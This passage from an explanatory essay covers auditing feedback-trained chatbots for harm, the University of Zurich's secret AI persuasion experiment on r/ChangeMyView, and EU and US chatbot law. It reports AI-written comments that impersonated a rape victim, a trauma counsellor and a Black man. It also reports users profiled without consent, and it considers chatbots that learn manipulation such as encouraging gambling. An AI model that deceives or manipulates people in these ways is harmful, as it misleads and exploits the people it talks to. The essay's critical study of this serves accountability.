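Sampling by subgroup helps only if the auditor knows which subgroup to check. If one of 50 equal groups of users contained exactly the affected users, an auditor who read four conversations from each group would still have a 66% chance of missing the problem. Reading 29 from every group would take 1,450 conversations, almost as many as a random sample needs.

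An auditor could narrow the search for harmful behaviour by using the system's records to find the users for whom the policy or the reward has changed most since the last round, and starting with them. Test conversations can also help if the simulated users give the cues that might trigger harmful behaviour. The standard tests used by Williams and colleagues apparently lacked those cues.

All these figures assume that auditors recognise every harmful conversation. If they recognise only half, a random sample of 200 misses them all 82% of the time. An operator who finds no harm in 200 conversations can therefore be 95% confident only that *recognisable* harm occurs in less than about 1.5% of conversations.

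### Consent and the University of Zurich experiment

None of these measures establishes whether the people supplying the feedback have agreed to take part. An undisclosed chatbot experiment on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView made consent a public controversy in 2025. People on the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind, which supplies a reward for persuasion.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), their preliminary summary, describes three versions of the system. The first received only the post. The second also received the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a language model had guessed from their posting history. The third used a model trained on past comments that had won deltas. Each version generated 16 replies to a post, and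 a language model chose one in a knockout tournament.

| Version | Comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Post only | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| With personal details | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Trained on winning comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human comments | 3% | 2% to 3% |

Profiling people made no detectable difference, so dropping it would probably have reduced persuasion very little. The version trained on human approval did worst of the three, but the training may not be the reason, because that version used a single model and the others used a mixture. The researchers had commented on 1,061 posts but excluded those that were later deleted, which left 478. If people were more likely to delete a post after an unconvincing exchange, the reported persuasion rates are too high.

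The researchers used the strictest form of human approval, in which one of them read every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful or unethical. They still posted comments in which the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to the forum moderators' statement in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025). Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed a social or professional identity or a personal experience. They also found references to other people's identities in 46%, a broad category that includes passing mentions of teenagers. Human approval doesn't prevent false identities if the reviewers don't consider them harmful.

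The researchers said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. In their profiling prompt, they falsely told the language model that the users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024, along with plans for three other studies. It called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice wasn't binding. The moderators say the researchers later switched from values-based arguments to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

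The moderators learned of the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and told the forum on 26 April. They had asked the university to discourage publication. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the university's reply that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The principal investigator received a formal warning. After Reddit announced legal demands and banned the accounts, the researchers apologised and decided not to publish.

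Responsibility for the study remained unclear. In Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university said that the lead researcher had left before the study began and that no university researchers were involved while it ran. The university also promised stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities before such experiments.

Other persuasion experiments show that consent doesn't require telling people everything. Hackenburg and colleagues obtained informed consent but didn't reveal whether a participant's partner was human. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) disclosed that participants were talking to an AI, warned them that the information might be inaccurate, and corrected false claims afterwards. People who know they are in a study may behave differently, as the Zurich researchers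 argued, and this is a reason for caution about laboratory results. It hardly justifies experimenting on a community whose moderators say they would have refused.

The charity could obtain consent fairly easily by telling every user that it is testing different ways of asking for donations and letting them opt out. The notice might change how people respond, but the comparison between strategies would remain fair because everyone would see the notice before the system chose a strategy.

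### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to banning the behaviour that optimisation might produce. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits selling or using an AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or are meant to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

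Article 5(1)(b) prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but only if doing so materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

Neither ban mentions training on user feedback. An operator may reward a chatbot for donations or thumbs up, and the bans apply only if the chatbot uses prohibited techniques and meets the threshold of harm. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban on manipulative techniques applies even if nobody intended to manipulate. A chatbot that had learned to encourage a user's gambling could therefore fall under that ban.

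The charity's pressure strategy probably wouldn't, because a £5 gift made out of guilt is unlikely to count as significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) also doesn't list gullibility or dependence on a chatbot as vulnerabilities, so it might not protect group 2.

The bans have applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to *EU AI Act prohibited practices*. A year after the bans took effect, another article in the Future of Privacy Forum series found no announced enforcement. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that authorities must judge each case individually. This makes it hard to predict which practices they will treat as banned.

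American state laws on companion chatbots are more specific but address different risks. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators of AI companions to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a human. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements and adds protections for children, including reminders every three hours to take a break. It also lets people injured by a violation sue the operator.

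These two laws regulate what a chatbot discloses and how it handles certain dangerous conversations, but not the reward used to optimise its replies. An early version of the California bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent their chatbots from encouraging more engagement, but legislators removed that clause before passing the bill. Other states' rules may differ, and this area of law is changing quickly. The charity's chatbot would probably fall outside both laws anyway, because it isn't designed to sustain a relationship with its users.
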